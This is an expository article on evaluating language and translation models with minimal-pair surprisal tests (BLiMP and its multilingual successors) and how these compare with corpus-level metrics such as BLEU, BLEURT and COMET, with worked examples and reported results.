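# Minimal-pair surprisal tests of linguistic knowledge in language and translation models, compared with corpus-level translation metrics

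## How minimal-pair tests and translation metrics are scored

A language model computes the probability of each possible continuation of a text. To test what a model has learned about a language, researchers often use minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, with one sentence right and the other wrong. If the model gives the right sentence the higher probability across hundreds of pairs of the same type, that is evidence that it has learned the distinction. Translation researchers run the same test on translation systems and call it contrastive evaluation. They give the system a source text, a correct translation and a slightly altered copy of that translation.

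Developers usually measure translation quality instead with a corpus-level metric, such as BLEU, BLEURT or COMET. They have the system translate a whole test set and then compute a score for the overall quality of the output. A system can score well on such a metric and still fail a particular kind of minimal pair, or the reverse, in large part because the two scores are calculated differently.

### From probabilities to surprisal

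Language models work on tokens, the units into which software cuts a text: words, pieces of words or, in some models, single bytes. At each position the model takes the tokens so far and computes a number for every token in its vocabulary. A last step turns these numbers into probabilities that add up to one. To write text, software picks a token from this list, appends it and repeats the process. To score a sentence that already exists, software feeds the sentence in token by token and notes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. The probability of the whole sentence is the product:

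$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$.

Products of many small numbers are awkward to handle, so researchers take logarithms. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, $-\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})$. With base-2 logarithms, surprisal is measured in bits, so a token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/64 has 6 bits, and one with probability 1 has 0 bits. Using another base changes only the unit. Since the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, the surprisal of a sentence is the sum of its tokens' surprisals.

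A translation model does the same, but its probabilities also depend on the source. They have the form $p(y_t\mid F, y_{<t})$, where $y$ is the translation and $F$ is the source. The source need not be text. *Targeted Linguistic Analysis of Sign Language Models with Minimal Translation Pairs* (Karabüklü, Misra and colleagues, 2026) tests a model that translates American Sign Language into English, where $F$ is a set of features computed from the frames of a video.

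For a pair made of a right sentence $a$ and a wrong sentence $u$, the surprisal difference is

$$\Delta = S(u)-S(a)$$

where $S$ is the surprisal of a sentence. It is positive when the model prefers the right sentence. Pair accuracy is the share of the $N$ pairs in a test for which this holds:

$$\text{pair accuracy}=\frac{\text{number of pairs with }\Delta>0}{N}$$

Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Many papers report log-probabilities, which they call scores, instead of surprisals. A log-probability is a surprisal with the sign reversed, so the option with the higher score counts as the model's choice, and the accuracy is the same. Pair accuracy counts every correct pair equally, whatever the margin, which is why Karabüklü and colleagues also plot the average surprisal difference.

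### Total, average or a single word

The formula for $\Delta$ leaves open how to compute $S$ for a whole sentence, and practice varies. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021), in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*, set out the two usual conventions. For a plain language model, the established method is to add up the log-probabilities of all tokens. For translation models, they follow earlier work and divide the sum by the number of tokens in the translation. This is length normalisation, and it turns total surprisal into surprisal per token:

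$$S_{\text{per token}}(y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}-\log p(y_t\mid F,y_{<t})$$

The two methods can rank the sentences of a pair differently only if the sentences have different numbers of tokens.

The following example and its surprisals are invented. The source is the French sentence *Elle n'a pas lu le rapport*. The matched sentence, which fits the source, is "She did not read the report", and the mismatched sentence drops the negation. The full stop is left out.

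| Sentence | Surprisal of each token (bits) | Total | Tokens | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She did not read the report | 1 + 4 + 1 + 3 + 1 + 2 | 12 | 6 | 2.0 |
| She read the report | 1 + 6 + 1 + 2 | 10 | 4 | 2.5 |

The mismatched sentence has lower total surprisal than the matched one, 10 bits against 12, so the surprisal difference is −2 and the pair counts as a failure. Per token, the difference is 2.5 − 2.0 = +0.5, so the same pair counts as a success with the same probabilities.

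Sentence length biases both total and average surprisal. Each token can only add to the total, so the total favours shorter sentences. This bias is severe when the wrong sentence is a shortened copy of the right one. One of Vamvas and Sennrich's test sets consists of German translations from which they deleted a whole clause. On total surprisal, the shortened copy would start with an advantage equal to the surprisal of the missing clause. The average favours sentences with many predictable tokens. For example, if the software splits a rare name into five tokens, the first may be very surprising and the other four almost certain, and those four lower the average.

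Sentence length also depends on the tokens used to measure it. The sign language translation model that Karabüklü and colleagues study writes its English in bytes. One of their pairs consists of "Ann hates fish but likes chicken" and the same sentence with "Beth" in place of "Ann". The two sentences have the same number of words, but the second is one byte longer.

A third option is to ignore the rest of the sentence and compare surprisal only at the critical word, the one that differs. Suppose two sentences are identical except for the word at position $k$. Their difference in total surprisal then has two parts:

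$$\Delta_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\Delta_k}_{\text{at the critical word}}+\underbrace{\sum_{t>k}\Delta_t}_{\text{over the words after it}}$$

The later words are the same in both sentences, but the model computes their probabilities after a different word, so they can still affect the total. Scoring only the critical word removes this effect. This gives a cleaner comparison when the error is complete at that word, as with a wrong verb ending, but works less well when the difference is spread over several words. In the invented pair, the sentences first differ at the second token, "did" (4 bits) against "read" (6 bits), so the matched sentence would have the lower surprisal by 2 bits. But "did" is not yet a negation, since the sentence could still be "She did read the report". The model would get credit for the negation before "not" had appeared.

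When the two sentences in a minimal pair differ in length, an accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows the scoring rule, and figures from two papers are comparable only if both papers use the same rule.

### Wrong English and wrong translation

The term "minimal pair" covers two kinds of test, and Karabüklü and colleagues give an example of each. The first kind tests grammar. "The woman laughs" is correct English and "The woman laugh" is not, whatever the intended meaning. A language model can be tested on such pairs using the text alone, and large grammar benchmarks such as BLiMP consist of them. The second kind tests whether a translation matches its source. "The movie starts at 7" and "The movie starts at 8" are both good English, and which one is correct depends on what the signer says in the video.

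The terms matched and mismatched therefore suit translation pairs better than grammatical and ungrammatical. A preference is also evidence of different things in the two kinds of pair. In the grammar pair, a model that reliably prefers "laughs" has learned something about English, although exactly what is open to dispute. The translation pair is meant to test whether the model used the source, but the surprisal difference also reflects any preference the model would have whatever the source said. For example, films that start at 8 may be more common in the training text. If the test's makers swap numbers in both directions, these preferences should roughly cancel out over many pairs. They will not cancel if every wrong sentence differs from the right one in the same direction, say by losing a "not".

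A test of a translation system can include pairs that mostly test the target language's grammar and pairs that require the source sentence. A German translation with the wrong verb ending is ungrammatical regardless of the English source, so a pair built on that error mostly tests German grammar. One of Vamvas and Sennrich's pairs, by contrast, translates an English sentence about probes that "unexpectedly become faster or slower". The correct translation has *unerwartet* ("unexpectedly"), and the altered copy has *erwartet* ("expectedly"). Both are possible German sentences, though the altered one is a little odd, so the model needs the English to identify the correct one reliably.

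### BLEU: counting shared word sequences

Corpus-level metrics start from a translation that the system wrote by itself. The oldest of the three, BLEU, dates from 2002 and compares that translation with a reference translation, a human translation used as the standard. It does not use the source at all. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, describe it as the precision of n-grams weighted by a brevity penalty. An n-gram is a run of $n$ consecutive words, and precision is the share of the output's n-grams that also occur in the reference. In the usual form, with runs of one to four words,

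$$\text{BLEU}=\text{BP}\times(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}$$

where $p_n$ is the precision for runs of length $n$. The brevity penalty BP is 1 if the output is at least as long as the reference. For shorter output it is $e^{1-r/c}$, with $r$ the length of the reference and $c$ that of the output. Without it, a system could get high precision by writing only the few words it was sure of. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

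If the reference is "The movie starts at 7" and a system writes "The movie starts at 8", four of the system's five words are in the reference, as are three of its four two-word runs, two of its three three-word runs and one of its two four-word runs. The product of these fractions is 0.2, which gives a BLEU score of 66.9. Another system writes "The film begins at 7", which is correct, but its BLEU score is zero because it shares only three words and one two-word run with the reference. (Software usually smooths such zeros for single sentences, which raises the score but leaves it far below 66.9.) A metric that is sensitive only to wording cannot properly reward an equally good paraphrase, a weakness that Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) try to fix in *BLEURT*.

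To compute BLEU for a test set, the software adds up the matching n-grams and the total n-grams over all sentences and applies the formula once, instead of averaging the sentence scores. If the two outputs above made up a whole test set, the pooled precisions would be 7/10, 4/8, 2/6 and 1/4, which gives a BLEU of 41.3. The average of the two sentence scores, 66.9 and 0, is 33.4. Lavie and colleagues call averaging a "technically incorrect aggregation method" for BLEU and for chrF, a similar metric that counts runs of characters, but they use it in one part of their analysis to save computation.

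### BLEURT and COMET: learning from human ratings

Learned metrics replace the counting rule with a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation. Most of the ratings come from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which collects them to rank competing systems. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) explains that from 2017, WMT's annotators scored each segment from 0 to 100, a protocol called direct assessment. WMT has since moved to protocols where annotators mark individual errors, but the older ratings are still the most plentiful training data.

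BLEURT scores a system's output against a reference and, like BLEU, does not use the source text. Sellam and colleagues built it on BERT, a pretrained network that turns text into vectors, and added a layer that converts one of those vectors into a single number. Because human ratings were scarce, often a few thousand examples, they added a warm-up stage before the training on ratings. They took 1.8 million segments from Wikipedia and produced about 6.5 million altered sentences by masking words and having BERT fill the gaps, by translating into another language and back, and by dropping words. For each pair of original and altered sentences, the network learned to predict several automatically computed signals, among them the pair's BLEU score and whether one sentence entails or contradicts the other. Another signal is the log-probability that a translation model gives to one sentence as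 a round-trip translation of the other, divided by the first sentence's length. This is surprisal per token with the sign reversed, so a small part of BLEURT's training used what minimal-pair tests measure.

After this warm-up, Sellam and colleagues fine-tuned the network on human ratings, minimising the squared difference between its score and the human rating. On WMT's 2017 ratings of translations into English, average agreement with people, measured by Kendall's tau, was 0.625 for BLEURT and 0.324 for sentence-level BLEU. Without the warm-up, BLEURT reached 0.598.

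Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, added the source. Their metric takes in three texts: source, output and reference. A multilingual network encodes each one separately as a vector, which we can write $s$, $h$ and $r$. In the version that predicts a score directly, COMET then combines them into

$$[\,h;\ r;\ h\odot s;\ h\odot r;\ |h-s|;\ |h-r|\,]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element, and a further network turns this list into a score. The source appears only in comparison with the output. Rei and colleagues tried putting in $s$ by itself as well and gained next to nothing, and they reasoned that the most important information comes from the reference. COMET therefore has the source available, but that does not tell us how far a given score depends on it.

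They trained three models, each on a different type of human judgement. The first learned from 173,000 translations and their corrected versions to predict how much editing a translation needed. The second learned from 12,000 customer-support translations in which annotators had marked errors, with a major error weighing five times as much as a minor one and a critical error ten times as much. The third learned from pairs of translations of the same source, one of which people had rated higher. Its training moved the better translation closer to both the source and the reference than the worse one.

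All three metrics were also tested on pairs, by checking whether the metric gave the higher score to whichever of two translations of the same source people preferred. Kendall's tau, in the form WMT used, is the number of pairs on which the metric and people agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. For English into German in 2019, the ranking model reached 0.427 and BLEU 0.248, which correspond to agreement on about 71% and 62% of pairs. This resembles pair accuracy, with a metric in place of the language model, but the pairs are not minimal. Two systems' translations of a sentence can differ in many ways at once, so a metric can do well on such pairs and still be poor at detecting a changed number or a missing "not".

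The BLEURT or COMET score for a whole test set is usually the plain average of the segment scores. A serious error in one segment therefore lowers the result only a little, and slightly better word choice elsewhere can offset it.

### Which metrics are standard in 2026

No single metric has replaced BLEU, and researchers now tend to report several of different types. WMT (2026) listed its planned baselines for that year's evaluation of metrics: BLEU and spBLEU (BLEU computed on pieces of words), chrF, BERTScore and YiSi-1, COMET-22, and four general-purpose language models acting as judges, including Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra. BERTScore and YiSi-1 match words in the output to words in the reference by how similar their vectors are. COMET-22 is a later version of COMET, trained on direct assessments. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar mix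 of metrics: chrF, xCOMET-XXL (a larger relative of COMET), the learned metric MetricX-24, and GEMBA V2, which prompts GPT-4.1 for a rating.

The metric that agrees best with human judgments has changed from year to year. In 2025, Lavie and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 was the best plain language-model judge of which of two systems was better overall, scoring 0.849 (where 1 is perfect agreement) against 0.789 for chrF and 0.709 for COMET-22. On individual segments it scored 0.489, while YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore led with about 0.55. They had no firm explanation for why such simple metrics did so well, but they noted that the texts were harder and the segments longer than in earlier years.

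In the 2026 results, the language models lead on segments too. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026) reprints some of these results and presents its own judge. Averaged over segments and systems, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.830, chrF 0.746 and COMET-22 0.736. The team writes that all judges based on language models clearly beat the conventional metrics, but in its table a judge built on Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.697, below both chrF and COMET-22. The averages are not comparable with those of 2025 because WMT changed how it measures agreement for segments.

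WMT's test material has also changed. Up to 2024, each segment was a single sentence. Segments are now several sentences long, so a single wrong word is a smaller share of the text the metric scores. WMT made its 2026 references by correcting machine translations or by generating and selecting them automatically.

BLEURT is not one of WMT's baselines, but it is still used elsewhere. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) uses it to judge how well a model reconstructs a text whose wording may vary. Karabüklü and colleagues name BLEU and BLEURT as the typical measures for sign language translation. A likely reason is that COMET requires a source text, which a video of someone signing doesn't provide, while BLEURT needs only the English translation and an English reference.

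### Grading output and grading preference

Translation metrics score the text a model generates, while minimal-pair tests check which of two given sentences the model assigns a higher probability. Vamvas and Sennrich describe the pair test as a forced choice, and as a different interface from the one users see. In normal use, a translation system searches among all the sentences the model could generate for a highly probable one and outputs it. The model predicts each word based partly on the words it has already generated. In a pair test, those earlier words come from the given sentence.

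Passing a pair therefore does not guarantee a good translation. If a model gives "The movie starts at 7" a probability of one in a million and "The movie starts at 8" one in ten million, it passes the pair. Asked to translate, it may still write "The film opens tonight" because it gives that sentence a far higher probability than either. A metric would rightly give this output a low score, but the score would not show that the model had given the correct hour a higher probability than the wrong one. Conversely, the output with the wrong hour got a BLEU of 66.9 because everything else in it was right.

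A translation metric needs only the finished text, so it works on any system, including a commercial one that gives no access to its internals. A minimal-pair test needs the probability of every token, so Karabüklü and colleagues had to choose a translation system that provides these probabilities. Someone must also decide in advance which distinction matters and write a wrong sentence that differs from the correct one in that distinction and, ideally, in nothing else.

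## BLiMP and its successors: grammar tests for language models

In 2016, Tal Linzen, Emmanuel Dupoux and Yoav Goldberg found an easy way to produce ungrammatical sentences in large numbers. They took sentences from Wikipedia and switched the verb between singular and plural, which turns "The cat eats mice" into "The cat eat mice". Then they checked which verb form had the higher probability under a language model, given the same opening words. The neural networks of the time made many errors when the verb was far from its subject, or when a noun of the other number, which linguists call an attractor, came between them. In "The keys to the cabinet are", for example, the attractor is the singular "cabinet".

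Switching the verb tests only agreement. Rebecca Marvin and Linzen (2018) wrote small grammars that generate both sentences of a pair, so they could also test reflexive pronouns such as "himself" and words such as "ever". They compared the probabilities of whole sentences, as most later benchmarks do. But their vocabulary had fewer than 200 entries, and they left large areas of grammar untested.

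### BLiMP: 67,000 English pairs

Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) built *BLiMP*, the Benchmark of Linguistic Minimal Pairs, to cover most of the topics that recur in syntax textbooks and fit into a minimal pair. It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs each, grouped into twelve phenomena. For each set, linguists wrote a template, and a program filled it from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 entries labelled with grammatical information, such as whether a noun is animate or a verb takes an object. The two sentences of a pair have the same number of entries, so length rarely favours one of them. The program produces some odd sentences, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but the oddity affects both sentences of the pair.

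To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues showed five pairs from each set to 20 people, who chose the more acceptable sentence in each pair. The majority agreed with the label on 96.4% of the pairs. Individuals agreed 88.6% of the time on average, and Warstadt and colleagues compare this figure with the models' pair accuracy. The table gives some of their results. The 5-gram model estimates the probability of each word from the four words before it, using counts from news text. GPT-2 is a neural language model that OpenAI released in 2019.

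| Phenomenon | Right sentence | Wrong sentence | 5-gram | GPT-2 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive agreement | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. | 47.9 | 99.6 | 97.5 |
| Determiner–noun agreement | Rachelle had bought that chair. | Rachelle had bought that chairs. | 70.0 | 93.3 | 92.2 |
| Subject–verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. | 60.3 | 89.0 | 90.9 |
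| Objects that verbs allow | Rose wasn't disturbing Mark. | Rose wasn't boasting Mark. | 71.9 | 78.3 | 90.0 |
| Negative polarity items | The truck has clearly tipped over. | The truck has ever tipped over. | 45.5 | 78.9 | 88.1 |
| Extraction islands | Which bikes is John fixing? | Which is John fixing bikes? | 57.2 | 70.6 | 84.9 |
| All 67 sets | | | 61.2 | 81.5 | 88.6 |

GPT-2 was about as good as people at agreement, although an attractor lowered its accuracy by 22 points. It scored lower on polarity items and islands, and the older neural models, trained on Wikipedia, were near chance on both.

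### "Ever" and extraction islands

A negative polarity item is a word or phrase that needs a certain kind of context, most often a negation. For example, "She does not drink milk anymore" is correct, but "She drinks milk anymore" is not. "Ever" is less strict, since it can also appear in a question ("Does she ever drink milk?") or after "only". The meaning of a negation has to extend over the polarity item, so having a negation somewhere else in the sentence is not enough. One BLiMP set tests this with pairs such as "Those turtles that are boring April could not ever break those couches", which is correct, and "Those turtles that are not boring April could ever break those couches", which is wrong because "not" applies only to the description of the turtles.

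GPT-2 got 95% of these pairs right and people got 81%. Its low average comes from other sets. It scored 55% on pairs like "Even these trucks have often slowed" and "Even these trucks have ever slowed", where the result depends on how common "have often" and "have ever" are as well as on what the model has learned about polarity. Another set compares "Should Monica ever grin?" with "Monica should ever grin". GPT-2 scored 67% on it. The three older models scored 1% or 2%, so they almost always preferred the wrong sentence, probably because questions are rare in encyclopedias and news.

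In the question "Who has Colleen aggravated before kissing Judy?", "who" is the object of "aggravated" but appears at the start of the sentence instead of after the verb. Linguists call this extraction. English does not allow the object of "kissing" to be extracted in the same way, so "Who has Colleen aggravated Judy before kissing?" is ungrammatical. Phrases like "before kissing Judy", from which nothing can be extracted, are called extraction islands.

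GPT-2 scored 91% on this type of island but 42% on another, where people scored 90%. In the second type, the right sentence is "What lights could Spain sell and Andrea discover?" and the wrong one is "What could Spain sell lights and Andrea discover?" On islands formed by a clause that serves as the subject, GPT-2 scored 35% and people only 61%, so the test sentences themselves may partly explain the low scores.

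A high score on one set can also mislead. GPT-2 scored 97% on pairs where "that" is right and "who" is wrong, as in "Danielle finds out that many organizations have alarmed Chad". It scored 56% on pairs where "who" is right, as in "Nina has learned who most men sound like". A general preference for "that" would produce this pattern. Warstadt and colleagues therefore recommend looking at several sets before concluding that a model has learned a rule.

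### How models score in 2025 and 2026

Warstadt and colleagues estimated that the two older types of neural network would need well over 10<sup>20</sup> tokens of training text to match people on polarity items and islands, far more than any model has had. Later models reached that level with much less text, at least when researchers ask them directly. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, showed 348 BLiMP pairs to Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-6 Luna and asked which sentence was more natural. In 1.7% of the pairs, at least two of the three models chose the sentence that BLiMP labels as wrong.

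Scores based on sentence probability have hardly changed since 2019. In *FreqBLiMP*, White and Arase (2026) tested seven open models before any chat training, including Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. The models averaged 79.7% on the original BLiMP, slightly below GPT-2's 2019 score. The same phenomena remain hard on this measure. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of BLiMP scores from 25 papers, found median accuracies above 85% for every kind of agreement and below 75% for polarity items and islands.

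A sentence's probability also depends on how natural its content is and how common its words are, and researchers disagree about how well probability measures knowledge of grammar. White and Arase generated new pairs from BLiMP's templates, asked models whether each sentence was grammatically acceptable, and compared the probability of "Yes" for the two sentences in each pair. Compared with using sentence probabilities, this method raised Qwen2.5 72B's accuracy from 76.6% to 85.9%. It lowered the smallest Gemma model's accuracy from 77.3% to 52.9%, so the method only works if the model can answer the question.

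Chat training can widen the gap between the two methods. The chat version of Gemma 4 31B scored 58.9% by sentence probability and 88.3% by yes-or-no question, the best result in the study. Chat models are trained on dialogue, so the probability they assign to a sentence on its own may be a poor measure of its grammaticality. White and Arase write that chat training consistently lowers accuracy by sentence probability, but in their table Llama 3.1 70B improved slightly, from 75.3% to 76.4%.

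*Explain-then-Process* (2025) reports that including an explanation of the grammar rule in the prompt raised GPT-4o's accuracy on BLiMP's polarity items from 73.3% to 98.7%, but improved its accuracy on island items only modestly.

### From treebanks to 101 languages

Writing templates requires a linguist who knows the language. In *MultiBLiMP 1.0*, Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues (2025) instead built 128,321 pairs in 101 languages automatically from treebanks. These are collections of sentences in which linguists have marked the grammatical structure, such as which noun is the subject of which verb. The software finds a subject and its verb, looks up a form of the verb with the wrong number, person or gender, and replaces the original verb with it.

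Before this last step, the software must check that the language requires agreement, which it does by counting how often verbs agree with their subjects in the treebank. In Turkish, for example, the plural ending on the verb is optional, so switching a plural verb to the singular produces another correct sentence, and a model that preferred it would be wrongly penalized. When a plural subject comes before its verb, the verb is plural 98.9% of the time in Dutch and 16.1% of the time in Turkish. Jumelet and colleagues dropped every type of agreement whose rate was significantly below 90%. They kept uncertain cases, which are the only kind in 14 of the 101 languages.

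Llama 3 70B and Gemma 3 27B did best, with 90.2% each. Both scored about 99% on English, but 81.1% and 78.3% respectively on the 60% of languages with the least text on the web. Goldfish, a family of small models each trained on a single language, beat all the large models in 14 languages. The distance between subject and verb, which caused many errors in 2016, no longer made the models less certain, but attractors still did. The models were also less certain when the tokenizer split the correct verb form into more tokens than the incorrect one, which is the length bias of total surprisal again.

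MultiBLiMP covers only agreement with the subject because treebanks make this easy to test. They mark subjects, verbs, number, person and gender in the same format for every language, and changing one word form creates the error. They have no labels for extraction islands or polarity items. Indo-European languages are well represented because they have the most treebanks and this kind of agreement is especially common in them. The test may also be too easy. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) calls it "fairly simple", since Goldfish models with 125 million parameters average 95.8% on European languages.

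### Polarity items in 33 languages

With more work, treebanks can yield other kinds of pairs. Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) did this for polarity items in *BLiMPPI*. They compiled a list of these items for each language, using the linguistic literature where possible and otherwise searching for words that mostly occur near a negation. Then they looked for real sentences containing the items and removed or replaced whatever allowed the item to appear. For example, "Have you sent this to congress yet?" became "You have sent this to congress yet." BLiMP's polarity pairs test only the word "ever".

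Polarity items are rare, so Güven and colleagues generally needed treebanks of at least 100,000 words, with negation marked so that software could find it. That left 33 languages and 12,866 pairs. Russian has 4,199 pairs and Indonesian has six, but the two languages count equally in the averages.

Twelve multilingual models averaged 92.0%, and the best, Gemma 3 27B, reached 97.9%. On English, all twelve scored above 98%. That is far better than typical results on BLiMP's polarity items, which suggests that BLiMP's pairs are hard partly for reasons other than polarity. *Under the Influence* (2026), a study of how training data affects grammar, also reports problems with these BLiMP pairs and uses pairs from BLiMPPI instead.

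### Three competing forms in Georgian

Georgian marks the subject and object of a sentence with case endings, and the right ending depends on the tense. In "The child draws a picture", "the child" is *bavshvi*, in the nominative case. In "The child drew a picture", it is *bavshvma*, in the ergative. In a form that resembles the English perfect, it is *bavshvs*, in the dative. Gallagher and Heyer (2026), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models on Georgian Case Alignment*, built 370 tests that compare all three forms of a noun. A model passes a test only if it gives the right form a higher probability than both others, so guessing would score 33%, instead of the 50% expected with two options.

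The ergative was the hardest case for most of the seven models. Multilingual BERT, an early Google model that covers 104 languages, scored 92% to 100% on the tests where the answer was nominative, 36% and 42% on the dative tests, and 8% on the ergative ones. A model that almost always preferred the nominative would get very similar results, so the high scores don't prove that Multilingual BERT had learned when to use that case.

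Gallagher and Heyer point to frequency as a likely cause. Their treebank has 11,438 nominative and 10,034 dative forms but only 475 ergative forms, so a native speaker had to supply some of the ergative forms for the tests. But frequency cannot be the whole explanation, since most models did much worse on the dative than on the nominative, even though the dative is almost as common. The best of the seven models, which had 1.3 billion parameters and additional training on Georgian, scored 84% on the ergative.

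The scoring rule greatly affected the results. The larger XLM-RoBERTa model, for example, scored 94% on nominative subjects when Gallagher and Heyer compared only the nouns, but 48% when they compared whole sentences.

### Writing pairs by hand in Romanian

MultiBLiMP has 2,056 Romanian pairs, all on agreement. In *BLiMP-RO*, Popa, Feroiu and colleagues (2026) list what these leave out, such as the word *pe*, which Romanian puts before some direct objects, and the second negation it requires in sentences like *Nimeni nu a venit* ("Nobody came", literally "nobody not has come"). They wrote 493 pairs by hand, covering 50 phenomena. They then had Claude Opus 5.5 write more in the same style and kept the 5,942 that human annotators all accepted.

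To score the pairs, they adjusted for word frequency as well as length:

$$\text{SLOR}(s)=\frac{\log p(s)-\log p_u(s)}{|s|}$$

Without the second term, this would be the average log-probability per token. Here $p_u(s)$ is the product of the overall frequencies of the sentence's tokens. Subtracting its logarithm keeps a rare word from lowering the score much.

EuroLLM, a European model with nine billion parameters, scored 96% on MultiBLiMP's Romanian pairs, which test only agreement, but 82% on the handwritten pairs, where people scored 96%. Testing agreement alone would therefore have overstated EuroLLM's knowledge of Romanian grammar. RoBERT, a much smaller model trained only on Romanian, scored 98% on MultiBLiMP's pairs and 92% on the handwritten ones.

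### What a word-sequence model can solve

Some pairs can be solved using only short, common word sequences. A 5-gram model uses nothing else, so its score gives an idea of how well a model can do with such surface cues alone. Güven and colleagues trained one for each language, and the average on BLiMPPI was 63.2%, close to the 61.2% on BLiMP. On the handwritten Romanian pairs, models that use only three-word sequences scored between 55% and 62%.

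The 5-gram model's average of 63.2% is partly luck. It would get that score by recognising the right sentence in about 26% of pairs and guessing on the rest. It scored 83.4% on German but 34.1% on Persian, where its short sequences favoured the wrong sentence in most pairs. The multilingual models' 98.2% on German is therefore weaker evidence of grammatical knowledge than their 98.5% on English, where the 5-gram model scored only 62.3%.

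Güven and colleagues also separated the pairs that the 5-gram model got right from those it got wrong. The multilingual models averaged 94.5% on the first group and 87.7% on the second, and this split predicted errors better than anything else they examined. The gap was 13.1 points for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 2.8 for the largest, so large models seem to depend very little on sequences of up to five words. They could still be using a cruder cue than the grammatical rule, such as whether a negation occurs anywhere in the sentence, which is why pairs like the one about the turtles are useful.

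White and Arase tested another surface cue, the familiarity of the words. They regenerated all 67 BLiMP sets with common, rare and very rare words. In the original BLiMP, 9.3% of the word combinations they checked, such as a verb and its object, never occur in a large corpus of American English. With very rare words this rose to 86.3%, yet average accuracy fell only from 79.7% to 76.0%. Accuracy on agreement fell little, and the largest losses came where the answer depends on a property of the particular word. For example, "Splicers weren't readjusted" is correct but "Splicers weren't flounced" is not, because "flounce" does not take an object. On one set of such passives, accuracy was 14 points lower with very rare words than with common ones. On the sets where models had declined, native speakers could not decide on 32.5% of the pairs with very rare words, often because they did not know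 a word.

### Whether speakers agree with the labels

A pair is only a fair test if speakers of the language agree on which sentence is right. Warstadt and colleagues checked five pairs out of every thousand, and MultiBLiMP has no systematic check by native speakers. Güven and colleagues asked speakers of 17 languages to review samples of up to 30 pairs. The reviewers found that a pair did not show the intended contrast in 9.6% of judgements overall and 30% for English. The researchers had deliberately included pairs on which models strongly preferred the wrong sentence, so the rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower. They then corrected or removed the faulty pairs. Popa and colleagues had at least 50 people judge each handwritten Romanian pair.

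The label can also come from an authority. *QFrBLiMP* (2025) takes its Quebec French pairs from the advice pages of the province's language office, which list correct and incorrect usage. Its labels therefore reflect the office's recommendations, and speakers may disagree with them. Twelve native speakers judged each pair, so readers can see where their judgments differ from the labels.

Tang and Qu used these individual judgements to test whether language models could take over the checking. They used the 348 BLiMP pairs that people had judged and 1,693 of the Quebec French ones. A good checker should find the 19 BLiMP pairs and 112 French pairs on which at most half of the judges had chosen the sentence labelled as right.

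Gemini, Claude and GPT-6 Luna agreed with the human majority on 94% to 95% of the BLiMP pairs when asked to choose between the two sentences, slightly more often than a panel of five people did. But they found only 9% to 20% of the pairs whose labels people rejected, compared with 47% for a single person. Because most labels are right, a checker that approved every pair would agree with the majority on about 94.5% of them and find no faulty labels.

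### Why filtering with a model makes a benchmark easier

A language model used as a checker also rejects valid pairs, and these tend to be the ones that other language models get wrong. Suppose a model gets 850 of 1,000 valid pairs right, and a checker wrongly rejects 200 of the 1,000, including 140 that the model got right. The model got 710 of the remaining 800 right, so its accuracy rises from 85% to 89% even though the model has not changed.

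Tang and Qu found this effect in practice. Their main filter had Gemini rate each sentence from 1 to 5 and rejected a pair unless the correct sentence got the higher rating. They then scored ten open language models by sentence probability. Among the pairs people supported, the models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on those Gemini rejected than on those it accepted. Deleting the rejected pairs raised accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random did not change it.

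In the French set, Gemini rejected 426 pairs, but people had rejected the labels of only 85 of these. Qwen2.5 7B scored 87.9% on the full set, 91.0% after Tang and Qu removed the pairs that people rejected, and 94.4% after they removed the pairs that Gemini rejected. One pair contrasts *copinages*, a French word for favouritism among friends, with the English borrowing *plugs*. Eleven of the twelve judges chose *copinages*, matching the label, but most of the checkers rejected the pair, and only two of the ten models preferred the right sentence.

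The likely reason is that the checker and the models under test were trained on similar text. A sentence that the checker rates as unnatural therefore tends to get a low probability from the tested models too, even if speakers consider it fine. Tang and Qu did not test this explanation directly. Pairs that a single person rejected were also harder than average for the models, by 13.7 points, so some of the effect comes from pairs that are difficult in general. When Tang and Qu repeated the study on a Dutch benchmark, the gap was 13.4 points and the gain from filtering was 1.6 points. Filtering barely changed the ranking of the models, so it mainly distorts claims about how close they are to mastering a grammar. Tang and Qu recommend sending rejected pairs to human judges instead of deleting them.

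Model-written pairs may carry a similar risk. EuroLLM scored 82% on the handwritten Romanian pairs and 91% on the ones Claude wrote for the same 50 phenomena. The small models that Popa and colleagues trained on captions of children's videos did no better on Claude's pairs than on the handwritten ones.

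## Whether a higher probability shows knowledge of grammar

In 1957 Noam Chomsky argued that a sentence can be grammatical and still be very improbable. His example was "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Nobody had any reason to say it, yet English speakers accept it as grammatical and reject "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". An ungrammatical sentence can also be more probable than a grammatical one. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "The key to the cabinets are on the table". English speakers easily make this agreement error, and they almost certainly produce the sentence more often than a correct but unusual one about a key too rusty to fit its keyhole.

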